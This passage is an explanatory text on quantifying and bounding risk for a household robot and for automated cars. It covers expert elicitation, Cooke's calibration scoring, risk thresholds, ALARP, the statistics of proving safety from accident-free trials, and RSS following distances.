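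The weakness is clearest at the larger distances. At 12.5 cm, the upper limit, which is meant to be cautious, is 0.00095. This is lower than the highest estimate, Expert D's 0.001. At 15 cm, all five experts estimate zero, so the mean, the standard deviation and the upper limit are also zero. A limit of zero implies that a fire is impossible, which even a long series of trials without a fire could not prove.

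Experts who answer zero may not have meant that a fire is impossible. An expert who thinks one bowl in 2,000 would cause a fire may well write zero if the answer has to be a whole number of fires per 1,000 trials. At that rate, a robot that put a bowl in such a place twice a day would have about a 31% chance of causing a fire within a year. An engineer can avoid the false zero by asking for a range, or by setting a minimum likelihood that applies whenever the premise is true.

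The example also shows why a likelihood needs a period of time. Under the textbook definition in TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, engineers usually state the probability of an event per year, so multiplying it by a loss in euros gives a risk in euros per year. Ertle asks about trials without saying how long one lasts, so one expert may imagine the bowl staying beside the plate for a minute and another may imagine it staying there overnight.

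### A curve that turns negative

The planner also needs a likelihood at distances between those in the table. Ertle fits a fifth-degree polynomial to the seven upper limits and prints it with rounded coefficients, where d is the distance in centimetres:

likelihood = −0.000003d⁵ + 0.0001d⁴ − 0.002d³ + 0.0166d² − 0.0748d + 0.1836

The formula is supposed to apply from 0 to 15 cm. It works near the plate but goes badly wrong further away:

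| Distance (cm) | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 | 12.5 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' upper limit | 0.184 | 0.073 | 0.043 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.00095 | 0 |
| Printed formula | 0.184 | 0.073 | 0.028 | −0.04 | −0.20 | −0.54 | −1.17 |

The printed formula returns negative probabilities beyond about 6 cm because its coefficients are rounded. Refitting the polynomial gives a coefficient of about 0.000115 for d⁴, which the printed version rounds to 0.0001. At 10 cm, where d⁴ is 10,000, this lowers the result by 0.15, and rounding the coefficient of d⁵ lowers it by another 0.05. The unrounded polynomial stays within about 0.003 of the limits at all seven distances, though it is slightly too low at 5 cm and 10 cm.

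A planner that used the printed formula would choose a dangerous action. The 2010 cost formula scores an action as 1 plus its risk value in per cent. Putting the bowl 10 cm from the hot plate would therefore score 1 − 20 = −19, and the robot would take a detour to leave it there. Dijkstra's algorithm would also become unreliable, because adding an action could lower the total score. A risk threshold would not help, since a negative number is below any threshold.

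Joining neighbouring limits with straight lines avoids the problem. At 6 cm, for example, the line between 0.043 and 0.020 gives 0.034, whereas the printed formula gives 0.007. Every point on such a line lies between the two limits that the line joins, so it can't be negative unless one of them is. A more cautious engineer could use the limit for the next shorter distance in the table, which is 0.043 for a bowl at 6 cm. This won't understate the limit at 6 cm as long as the risk doesn't rise with distance. Neither method corrects the experts' zero at 15 cm.

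### Testing the experts

The five experts' answers about fires don't show whether they are good at estimating such things. In the late 1980s, the mathematician Roger Cooke proposed testing experts on other questions first and giving more weight to those who do well. Colson and Cooke (2018) explain the method in *Expert Elicitation*.

Each expert answers about ten *calibration questions* from their own field. The analysts know the true answers or soon will, but the experts do not. For example, a kitchen expert might estimate how hot a worktop gets 5 cm from a cooking plate after ten minutes. For each question, the expert gives three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the scale into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers.

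The analyst then calculates how far the actual shares differ from the expected ones:

T = 2N × sum of [s × ln(s / p)] over the four intervals

N is the number of questions, s is the share of true answers that fell in an interval, and p is the expected share. An empty interval adds zero to T. The expert's score for *statistical accuracy* is the probability of getting a T at least this large if the expert's stated chances are correct. The analyst reads this probability from a standard chi-squared table.

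Suppose one expert has five of the ten true answers in each of the two middle intervals, which gives a T of 2.1 and a score of about 0.55. A second expert has one true answer in the lower middle interval, four in the upper middle interval and five above the highest value the expert gave, which gives a T of 19.1 and a score of about 0.0003. The second expert keeps underestimating, which is the most dangerous habit in someone who estimates accident likelihoods.

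The method also rewards narrow ranges, since an expert who says that between 0% and 100% of bowls may burn gives no useful information. The analyst multiplies each expert's accuracy score by a score for how informative their ranges are. In a typical study, the informativeness score differs between experts by a factor of about three, so it can't make up for very poor accuracy. Experts whose accuracy is below a cut-off get no weight.

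Most experts do badly on this test. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) collected 49 studies with 530 experts and found that about three quarters of the experts scored below 0.05, the usual level for rejecting a statistical hypothesis. In an earlier set of 33 of these studies, Colson and Cooke found that about a third of the experts, all of them established in their fields, scored below 0.0001.

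A manufacturer also cannot identify good estimators by their reputation. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts rated one another. The ratings correlated with years of experience and publication records, but not with how well the experts performed.

These differences are too large to be luck. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. In 20 of the 49 studies, the panel's real average accuracy ranked in the top 5% of its shuffled versions. If the experts had been equally skilled, this would have happened in two or three studies.

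The weights' benefit to the final estimate is less certain. Cooke and colleagues tested it by setting the weights with 80% of the calibration questions and checking them on the rest. The weighted combination scored better overall than a simple average of the experts' distributions in 42 of the 49 studies. An earlier analysis by Robert Clemen had found an advantage in only nine of 14 studies, which could have been due to chance.

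But the improvement came from narrower ranges. The mean accuracy score on the test questions was 0.43 with weights and 0.54 without them, while a perfectly accurate expert would average 0.5. A narrow range helps someone deciding how much to spend on a sea wall. But a conservative robot may miss a hazard if the range is too narrow, whereas a range that is too wide makes it take some unnecessary detours, so there is a good case for weighting all the experts equally.

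The method has other problems. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) points out that calibration questions add to everyone's work and are hard to choose, and that all the weight often goes to a single expert. This happened in 13 or 15 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, depending on how the analysts calculated the weights. Colson and Cooke reply that adding a second expert often only dilutes the best expert's answers. That may be true of the calibration questions, but if one expert gets all the weight, the robot's maker depends on that person's view of kitchen fires.

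The newest criticism is that the score assumes the questions are independent. Suppose all ten questions for the kitchen experts come from tests on one cooking plate that happened to run unusually hot. A good expert might then underestimate all ten temperatures for that one reason. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated experts who stated correct chances but answered related questions. A test that should have rejected 5% of them rejected up to 68%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't solve the problem, because if every pair has a correlation of at least 0.25, even an unlimited number carries no more information than about 15 independent questions. Calleo proposes corrected scores, but they depend on how the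 analyst models the relationship between the questions.

An expert who does well on calibration questions about worktop temperatures may still be poor at telling a chance of one in 1,000 from one in 100,000. Good calibration questions would have to be about rare events, but nobody knows the answers to those questions.

This research also has a simpler lesson for Ertle's study, in which five experts each gave one number per distance. Cooke and colleagues advise against asking for a "best guess", because experts may take it to mean the average, the middle or the most probable value. Averaging such guesses also works poorly. In one survey, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their middle estimates was 533, but the true number was 200. When the analysts combined the experts' full ranges into one distribution, its middle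 value was close to 200. Across about 570 predictions, the error from averaging best guesses was typically 1.46 times the error from combining full ranges with equal weights.

*Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) shows how an engineer can combine experts' ranges conservatively. Its computer security model requires an estimate of how well a protective measure works. In its sample survey, eight experts each give a middle estimate and a value they think the true figure has a 90% chance of not exceeding. The model combines their distributions in a way that preserves their disagreement. It then calculates four central values, the mean and the median with and without weights for expertise, and uses the lowest until real observations are available. A robot's maker could similarly calculate several central values for the likelihood of fire and use the highest. However, the weights for expertise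 are based on the experts' ratings of themselves, and experts' poor record at rating one another gives little reason to rely on their self-ratings.

### How bad is a fire?

It is hard to rate a house fire and a burnt finger on the same severity scale, even though severity seems easier to estimate than likelihood because people know what a fire does. Ertle uses the Hicks scale, which runs from 0 to 100 and assigns 100 to "multiple fatalities and injuries". Ertle rates a fire at 100 and divides by 100 to get a severity of 1.

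Ertle ranks hazards by giving 1,000 points to one or more deaths, 100 to a permanent injury, 20 to a severe injury that heals, and 3 to an injury that needs only first aid. Dividing by 1,000 gives severities of 1, 0.1, 0.02 and 0.003. A planner that multiplies these severities by likelihoods treats one death as equal to ten permanent injuries or about 333 minor burns. It also treats a fire that kills five people like one that kills a single person, because any number of deaths scores 1,000. Severe damage to property, such as a wrecked kitchen, scores 20, the same as a broken leg.

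These exchange rates are value judgements. Nobody can find them by experiment, and an expert on plastics has no special authority to set them. It would be better for the manufacturer to publish them, so that householders and regulators can object.

Setting the severity of every fire to 1 is also a choice. Yellman (2000), in *The Three Facets of Risk*, warns that people often take severity to mean the greatest possible loss, which can make the result much too pessimistic or much too optimistic. Ertle's example is too pessimistic because the experts estimate the likelihood of any house fire, and the robot multiplies it by the severity of a deadly one. Suppose that one fire in 100 kills somebody and the other 99 only cause severe property damage, which has a severity of 0.02. The average severity is then 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.02, or about 0.03, and the risk value at contact falls from 0.184 to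 about 0.0055. The result would be too optimistic if the experts estimated only the likelihood of a deadly fire, because the risk value would leave out the damage from the other 99 fires.

Even with perfect estimates, multiplying probability by consequence loses information. On Ertle's scale, a minor burn that is certain to happen and a 0.3% chance of a death both have a risk value of 0.003, although hardly anyone would consider them equally bad. Kaplan and Garrick object to the formula "probability times consequence" for this reason, and say that risk is probability *and* consequence.

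Kaplan and Garrick describe risk with a curve that gives the probability of at least a certain amount of damage. The bowl on the warm plate from the first section has a likelihood of 0.4 for vapour of severity 0.2 and 0.02 for a fire of severity 1. If the two never happen together, the probability of damage of at least 0.2 is 0.42, and the probability of damage of 1 is 0.02. A bowl made of a different plastic might give off no vapour but have a likelihood of 0.1 for a fire of severity 1. Both bowls have a total risk value of 0.1, but the curves show that the second is five times as likely to cause a fire. With several kinds of damage, such as deaths and lost property, Kaplan and Garrick keep those separate too, and the curve becomes a surface.

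A planner still needs a way to rank its plans, and a curve does not provide one. But the robot can keep the curve for use during planning, because Ertle's principles already calculate likelihood and severity separately and the robot can store both. Its planner could then limit the probability of a death directly and use the product of likelihood and severity only to compare the remaining plans.

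## How low must the risk be, and how much evidence would show it?

Experts can estimate how often a plastic bowl beside a hot plate will start a fire, but they can't determine from their knowledge of plastics how much fire risk a household should have to accept. Somebody has to choose a *risk threshold*, the highest risk that the robot may take. The manufacturer then has to show that the robot doesn't exceed it, which can take far more evidence than anyone has for a household robot.

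### Four bands of risk

Ertle sets thresholds for the rough scores in the hazard worksheet (likelihood points times consequence points). The bands are adapted from the engineer Dirk Proske:

| Score | Category | Must the maker reduce the risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | Unacceptable | Yes |
| 101 to 1,000 | Undesirable | Yes, or as far as is reasonably practicable |
| 21 to 100 | Acceptable | As far as is reasonably practicable, or not at all |
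| Below 20 | Negligible | No |

Toxic vapour scores 8 × 100 = 800, which is undesirable. The maker has to reduce the risk but may stop when reducing it further would be unreasonable. A house fire scores 4 × 1,000 = 4,000, which is unacceptable, so the maker may not stop for that reason.

Either accident must become rarer than 1 in 10,000 to move down a single risk band. The fire keeps its 1,000 points for consequences, so it still scores 2,000 even if the safety principle makes it "very unlikely" (2 points, for a probability below 1%). Its score falls to 1,000, the top of the undesirable band, only at the lowest probability level, below 0.01%. The vapour must reach the same level for its score to fall to 100, which is acceptable.

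Ertle doesn't specify whether a risk of 1 in 10,000 is per placement of a bowl or per year of use, and these are very different risks.

### As low as reasonably practicable

In safety engineering, ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable." Ertle uses Clifton Ericson's definition, under which a risk is ALARP if someone can show that it has been reduced as far as is reasonable, given the costs and benefits of reducing it further.

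The standard applies between two limits. Above the upper limit, only extraordinary circumstances can justify the risk. Below the lower limit, the maker only has to make sure the risk stays there. Between the limits, the maker may leave a risk in place only if reducing it is impracticable or would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth.

The word "grossly" makes ALARP stricter than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. Suppose a heat sensor adds €60 to the price of a robot and prevents an expected €40 of harm over the robot's life. An ordinary comparison would justify leaving it out, but under ALARP the maker should probably fit it, because €60 is not grossly more than €40. If the sensor cost €4,000, the maker could leave it out.

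The same risk can also stop being ALARP without increasing. If the price of the sensor falls from €4,000 to €60, a maker can no longer justify leaving it out. ALARP is therefore a poor basis for a fixed risk limit in a planner, but a good reason to review the limit every few years.

### A budget for each kind of harm

A manufacturer could keep every hazard under its threshold and still sell a dangerous robot, because small risks add up. *The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) starts from the total risk instead. It proposes a method for automated driving that would replace part of ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electronic systems.

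Under that standard, engineers list combinations of a hazard and a driving situation, and rate each by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation occurs and whether a driver could still prevent the accident. Warg and colleagues object that an automated car meets practically endless situations, and that its driving partly determines which ones. If its brakes are weak, for example, it can drive more gently and leave a longer gap, so it will seldom need to brake hard. Engineers therefore can't treat the frequency of hard braking as a given, because it depends on the design they are assessing.

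The *quantitative risk norm* has two parts. A table of *consequence classes*, such as light injuries, moderate injuries and deaths, gives the highest acceptable frequency for each class. There may also be classes for events that hurt nobody, such as frightening a pedestrian. The engineers then sort every possible accident into *incident types* and give each type a maximum frequency. For every consequence class, the contributions of all the incident types must add up to less than the budget:

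sum over incident types of (frequency of the type × share that ends in this consequence) < budget for this consequence

In an example from Warg and colleagues, 70% of collisions with a pedestrian or cyclist at under 10 km/h cause light injuries and 30% cause moderate ones. Suppose that at higher speeds the shares are 40% light injuries, 50% moderate injuries and 10% deaths. With invented budgets, and frequencies per million hours of driving, the engineers could allow 12 slow collisions and 0.8 faster ones:

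| | Light injuries | Moderate injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 slow collisions | 8.4 | 3.6 | 0 |
| 0.8 faster collisions | 0.32 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| Total | 8.72 | 4.0 | 0.08 |
| Budget | 10 | 5 | 0.1 |

If the car has 14 slow collisions per million hours, light injuries rise to 10.12 and exceed their budget. Eliminating the faster collisions would reduce the total to 9.8, but that is probably much harder than avoiding two slow ones.

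Unlike a list of hazards, the list of incident types can be made complete if the engineers define the types so that every conceivable accident belongs to exactly one. But they still need a source for the figures in the table, and a complete list doesn't make those figures correct.

Warg and colleagues do not propose any budgets. They expect society and customers to set an upper limit on what is acceptable, and current engineering practice to show what is achievable. They also admit that people may dislike a document that openly permits a certain number of deaths. They think existing standards also permit deaths, but less visibly.

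A kitchen robot could have the same kind of budget. Suppose its maker accepts one death per million robot-years and reserves half of that for fires. If one fire in 100 kills someone, the robots can cause at most 50 fires per million robot-years, or one per 20,000 robot-years.

### One fire in a thousand what?

The planner needs this limit as a probability per placement because it evaluates one placement at a time. A robot that puts down a plastic bowl near the hob three times a day does so 1,095 times a year. A limit of one fire in 20,000 robot-years is therefore one fire in about 22 million placements.

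A likelihood of 0.001, the smallest above zero in the five experts' answers, looks cautious, but it is a probability per placement:

0.001 fires per placement × 3 placements per day × 365 days = about 1.1 fires per year

The chance of at least one fire within the year is about 67%. Ertle's wheeled robot accepted situations with a risk value of just under 0.1. If that were the probability of a house fire each time the robot put down a bowl, it would allow about two fires a week. An engineer who copied 0.1 from a demonstration into a product could not tell from the number alone that it might be too high.

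The 0.01% level in Ertle's table has the same problem. If it applies to each placement, a robot just under the limit could set fire to the house about once every nine years. If it applies to each year of use, the limit is one fire in 10,000 years, which is 1,095 times stricter.

A regulator would probably consider the risk from the whole fleet. With 100,000 robots in use, one fire per 20,000 robot-years means five fires a year, and each may reach the news. A householder might reasonably accept the risk from one robot while the public rejects the total, so whoever sets a threshold should specify whether it applies to a placement, a robot or a fleet, and over what period.

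### Constraints instead of a total

Some objections to a risk threshold apply however low it is set. Koopman and Widen argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that safety means satisfying a set of constraints, and that low total risk is only one of them.

They imagine an automated driving system that halves the number of road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. If 15 of every 100 people killed were pedestrians before, 30 of every 50 would be afterwards. Pedestrians would have good reason to object despite the lower total. Their other example is a car that rolls through stop signs when it detects nobody nearby. Even if this prevented enough rear-end collisions to reduce the total risk, the manufacturer would have programmed its cars to break the law.

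Some harms hardly appear in injury counts. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 robotaxi incidents, and in many of them the vehicles got in the way of emergency crews. Nobody definitively showed that the interference injured anyone. But 11 of the incidents happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district, and Koopman and Widen consider such a pattern a safety problem in itself.

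Similarly, a kitchen robot that switches off forgotten hobs may prevent more fires than it causes. Its maker could then cite the overall reduction in fires to excuse the robot for sometimes leaving plastic bowls on hot plates, unless a constraint forbids the robot from leaving them there.

However, we still need numbers when we use constraints. Koopman and Widen define a safety constraint as a limit on risk or on some other aspect of the system, and their examples include limits on individual risks and on the total. Even if a constraint contains no number, such as "never leave plastic on a hot plate", the system will sometimes violate it because a camera mistakes plastic for steel, so somebody has to decide how often that may happen.

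McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025), in *A modular risk concept for complex systems*, reach a similar position from their work on an autonomous ferry. They adopt the view that engineers control risk by enforcing constraints, and write each constraint as a contract. For example, the ferry guarantees to keep a minimum distance from obstacles, on the assumption that its sensors report where the obstacles are. Risk remains only because nobody can be certain that all the contracts hold, so McGeorge and Glomsrud ask how each guarantee could fail even if its assumptions are true. They assess the strength of the argument for each guarantee directly instead of assigning the guarantee a standard safety level.

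Warg and colleagues also doubt that good behaviour is enough. A rule such as "do not exceed the speed limit" affects how safe a car seems, but it would be hard to prove that a set of such rules is complete or that it leads to few accidents. Warg and colleagues therefore want the rules to help the car stay within a frequency budget. They don't think meeting the budget is sufficient either, because a car could meet it even if everyone it killed was a child, children being harder to avoid. The two approaches are compatible if the budget has separate limits for groups whose risk could be hidden in a total.

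### Britain's threshold in words

Britain has chosen a qualitative safety threshold for self-driving vehicles. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, which ministers must consider when they decide whether a vehicle may drive itself on public roads. *Automated vehicles: statement of safety principles consultation* (Department for Transport, 2026) sets out the two aims that the Act prescribes for the statement. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and roads in Great Britain should be safer with these vehicles than without them.

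In its June 2026 draft, the department proposes a safety standard equal to that of careful and competent drivers, not a higher one. It argues that nobody has defined a higher standard or a way to measure one, and that a stricter British rule could delay vehicles that would save lives. It also points out that a careful and competent driver is already better than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. The draft contains ten principles, according to *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, a summary by the law firm CMS.

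Much as in a driving test, examiners would judge vehicles by their behaviour, including how well they control their movements, anticipate hazards, obey traffic rules, deal with other road users and adapt to conditions. In workshops that the department commissioned, participants described careful and competent driving more readily in terms of behaviour than in terms of accident statistics.

But a test of a vehicle's behaviour cannot show that it meets the standard if the important accidents happen once in many millions of miles. The department assumes that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers will be as safe as those drivers and will make the roads safer. That assumption needs checking against accident rates, but police records don't separate careful drivers from careless ones. The Act provides for a yearly assessment of the vehicles' performance on the road, so the government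 will eventually have to compare rates.

The standard is not yet final. The consultation ran until 9 September 2026, according to the government's press release, *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026). Members of Parliament debated driverless vehicles on 25 November, and two days later Salisbury (2026) still described the statement as a draft in *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*.

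### What a record without accidents proves

Suppose a manufacturer wants to show that a robot causes a fire in fewer than 1 in 10,000 placements. The simplest evidence is a long series of placements without a fire. If each placement independently causes a fire with probability p, the chance of n placements without a fire is (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is large, a long record without a fire would be very surprising. The engineer therefore rules out every value of p for which the chance of such a record is below 5%. The largest value that remains is the 95% upper bound:

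(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p = about 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To get the bound down to 1 in 10,000, the manufacturer needs about 30,000 placements without a fire. At three placements a day, a single robot would take 27 years, while 1,000 robots would take ten days. If one fire occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the manufacturer needs about 47,000 placements with no second fire.

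The 5% is roughly the chance that a robot starting a fire in exactly 1 in 10,000 placements would still complete 30,000 placements without a fire.

Showing that the robot meets the stricter limit from the risk budget, one fire in 20,000 robot-years, would take 60,000 robot-years without a fire. That would take 10,000 households six years, and they would be using the robot before anyone had shown it was safe.

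The manufacturer can shorten the test by counting a more common event. If one in ten bowls left on a hot plate starts a fire, the manufacturer only needs to show that the robot leaves a bowl on a hot plate in fewer than 1 in 1,000 placements. This takes about 3,000 trials, and the plates in a laboratory can be hot every time. But the result then depends on the one-in-ten figure, which may come from experts instead of records.

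The trials must also be independent and resemble the robot's real use. Suppose the manufacturer carries out 300 placements in each of 100 kitchens, and fires occur only with one unusual kind of hob. Despite running 30,000 placements, the manufacturer has tested only 100 kitchens, so it can't rule out that about 3% of homes have such a hob. To learn about differences between kitchens, it needs to test in more of them rather than add placements in the same ones.

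### Hundreds of millions of miles

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this calculation to automated cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse than human drivers. That would take 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

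Ten years later, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has almost reached the smaller figure. Its fleet had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Reaching that figure would pass Kalra and Paddock's test only if there were no deaths. With one death, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles. Waymo's headline figures also combine deaths with serious injuries, and its comparison leaves out motorways, whereas the figure of 1.09 deaths is an average for all American roads.

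The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger, because they are more common. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same cities:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |

At these rates, Waymo had about three crashes involving serious injury or death where human drivers would have had about 58. Luck could be part of the reason for the low count, but it doesn't plausibly explain the difference, because even the 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate is about 0.03 per million miles, a seventh of the human rate.

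The company calculates the figures from crash reports that it must file with the US regulator, and it publishes the data for others to check. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, made a separate comparison. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the institute found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million driverless miles. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) says that the study covered 2021 to 2024, and that Waymo had a higher crash rate than human drivers in Austin, one of the four places studied. In Waymo's own figures up to June 2026, its cars had 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in Austin. The two Austin results don't contradict each other, because they cover different years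 and different kinds of crash, but the institute's result shows that an average over several cities can hide a higher crash rate in one of them.

Both studies compare Waymo with ordinary drivers. Britain's standard is a careful and competent driver, who would have fewer crashes than an ordinary driver, though nobody knows how many fewer. Waymo's margin for serious injuries is large enough that it could still match a driver considerably better than average. A company whose vehicles were only slightly safer than the average driver could not show from such data that it met the British standard.

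### When the robot or the kitchen changes

The rule of three assumes that p stays the same throughout the trials. A software update can change p, so strictly speaking each update restarts the count from zero. Suppose a manufacturer has 1,000 robots in use and updates them every month. Each version completes about 90,000 placements, so a record without a fire can only show that p is below 1 in 30,000. Showing that p is below 1 in 22 million would take the same fleet 60 years without a fire or an update.

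Few engineers would discard all their earlier evidence after changing the colour of an indicator light, but to keep it they need an argument that the change cannot have made a fire more likely. Safety principles help because an engineer can see what has changed. If the engineer has only widened a principle so that it forbids more, most of the old evidence still counts, although the robot may now go to other places with their own dangers. If the engineer has added an exception, the old evidence is little help in judging the risk of the placements it now allows.

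Repairs also change a vehicle, and a badly recalibrated camera can make a car more dangerous than the one that passed the test, even if the software is identical. Salisbury reports that the Institute of the Motor Industry, a British professional body, complained that the draft safety principles set no competence requirements for the people who repair driverless vehicles and recalibrate their equipment.

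The robot's surroundings can change even if nobody modifies the robot. When a household replaces a gas cooker with a ceramic hob, placements from the old kitchen no longer represent the new one. Koopman and Widen add that a machine in an open environment may face a very large number of hazards that are each extremely rare. If there were 10,000 such hazards, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of causing an accident per placement, together they would cause an accident in 1 of 100,000 placements. Finding and fixing ten of them would remove only a thousandth of the risk. Koopman and Widen therefore want safety engineering to continue for as long as the machine is in use, with reports from the field leading to corrections.

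### Assuming the worst prior belief

Manufacturers usually know something about a robot before its trials begin, from laboratory tests, an analysis of the design or the record of an earlier version. Bayes' theorem can combine this knowledge with the results of new trials, but it requires a complete prior distribution, a probability for every possible value of p, which no engineer can honestly supply. Choosing a curve for convenience may introduce optimistic assumptions that nobody intended.

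*Conservative Bayesian inference*, which researchers at City, University of London helped to develop, requires only a belief that the engineer can defend, such as "I am 50% confident that the robot causes a fire in at most 1 in 100,000 placements". Of all the prior distributions consistent with that belief, the method uses the one that gives the least support to the safety claim.

Suppose the claim is again that p is at most 1 in 10,000, and the trials produce no fires. The worst prior puts the whole 50% at exactly 1 in 100,000, the highest value that the stated belief allows. It puts the other 50% just above 1 in 10,000, where the claim is false but the robot is still likely to get through many trials without a fire. If c is the engineer's initial confidence, Bayes' theorem gives

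confidence after n trials = c × 0.99999ⁿ / [c × 0.99999ⁿ + (1 − c) × 0.9999ⁿ]

After 32,700 placements without a fire, 0.99999ⁿ is 0.72 and 0.9999ⁿ is 0.038. With c at 0.5, the confidence is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.038), or 95%. The number of trials needed for 95% depends heavily on the initial confidence:

| Initial confidence that p is at most 1 in 100,000 | Placements without a fire needed |
|---|---|
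| 10% | about 57,000 |
| 50% | about 33,000 |
| 90% | about 8,300 |

An engineer who starts at 50% therefore needs slightly more trials than the 30,000 from the rule of three. Prior knowledge reduces the testing needed only if it is strong. The method makes conservative assumptions only about what the engineer leaves unspecified, so it cannot check whether an engineer who starts at 90% is overconfident.

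The engineer's prior belief must also set a stricter limit on p than the claim the trials are meant to support. If the engineer is 90% confident that p is at most 1 in 10,000 and will say nothing more precise, the worst prior puts 90% of the probability at exactly 1 in 10,000 and 10% just above it. Trials cannot distinguish values this close, so confidence that p is at most 1 in 10,000 stays at 90% however many bowls the robot puts down safely.

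A single fire reduces the confidence in the claim to zero. The statement "at most 1 in 100,000" allows p to be zero, and the worst prior now puts the engineer's 50% there. A fire proves that p is not zero. To avoid this, the engineer also has to state a lower limit on p, for instance that no robot of this kind could do better than one fire in a million placements. With that limit, one fire among the 32,700 placements reduces the confidence from 95% to about 20%.

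## What does a conservative bound cost in task performance?

An automated car that leaves a longer gap is less likely to hit the vehicle in front, but fewer cars fit on the road. Engineers can estimate this loss of capacity because a short formula relates the gap to the assumptions behind it. They can also use the formula to work out which assumptions are worth measuring better.

### The worst case behind a following distance

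Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance and self-driving technology company Mobileye, proposed *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), a set of mathematical driving rules, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. RSS requires that the car never cause an accident and that it leave room for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. It doesn't require absolute safety, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't stop other cars from swerving into it, and a rule forbidding that position would keep the car off the road.

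The following distance is based on the worst case for the rear car. The vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car accelerates throughout its response time and then brakes only gently. The gap is long enough if the rear car still stops short of the vehicle ahead.

Let v_r and v_f be the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ the response time, and a the rear car's maximum acceleration. Let b be the braking the rear car is sure to achieve, and B the front car's maximum braking.

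- While responding, the rear car covers v_r ρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ.
- While braking, it covers another (v_r + aρ)² / (2b).
- The vehicle ahead covers v_f² / (2B) before it stops.

The rear car needs a gap as long as its own distance minus the distance covered by the vehicle ahead:

minimum gap = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

A negative result counts as zero. Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 s, the acceleration is 2 m/s², the rear car's braking is 4 m/s² and the front vehicle's is 8 m/s². Then

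minimum gap = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 m

If the manufacturer can assure braking of 6 m/s² instead of 4, the third term falls to 36.75 m and the gap to 22.0 m.

The formula compares only the two stopping points, which is enough when the vehicle ahead brakes harder than the rear car. After their speeds become equal, the vehicle ahead is slower, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that the rear car never hits the vehicle ahead if, whenever the gap becomes too short, it starts braking within the response time and keeps braking at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof assumes that the vehicle ahead never brakes harder than B and never rolls backwards.

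Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, checked the formula in a project supported by Intel, Mobileye's owner. They confirmed it for common situations but found that it can fail when the rear car has the better brakes. Suppose the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the vehicle ahead at only 4, with the other figures unchanged. The rear car would need 12 m less to stop, so the formula gives a gap of zero. But the rear car is still accelerating when the vehicle ahead starts to slow down, so it closes in by 1.9 m before its better brakes take effect. Koopman and colleagues added a calculation for such cases.

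### Which estimates matter most

The engineer has to supply six quantities. The table makes each of them 10% worse in turn, starting from the gap of 40.4 m:

| Quantity | Original value | 10% worse | Gap (m) | Increase (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own speed | 20 m/s | 22 m/s | 52.4 | 12.0 |
| Own assured braking | 4 m/s² | 3.6 m/s² | 46.5 | 6.1 |
| Speed of vehicle ahead | 20 m/s | 18 m/s | 45.1 | 4.8 |
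| Hardest braking of vehicle ahead | 8 m/s² | 8.8 m/s² | 42.6 | 2.3 |
| Response time | 0.5 s | 0.55 s | 42.0 | 1.6 |
| Own acceleration | 2 m/s² | 2.2 m/s² | 40.9 | 0.6 |

The car's own speed has the largest effect on the gap, but the car can measure it well. Its own braking matters more in practice because the estimate can easily be wrong by far more than 10%. If snow halves braking to 2 m/s², the gap grows to 95.5 m. Doubling the response time gives 56.5 m, and doubling the acceleration gives only 46.0 m. Koopman and colleagues likewise expect acceleration to be secondary when the response time is short.

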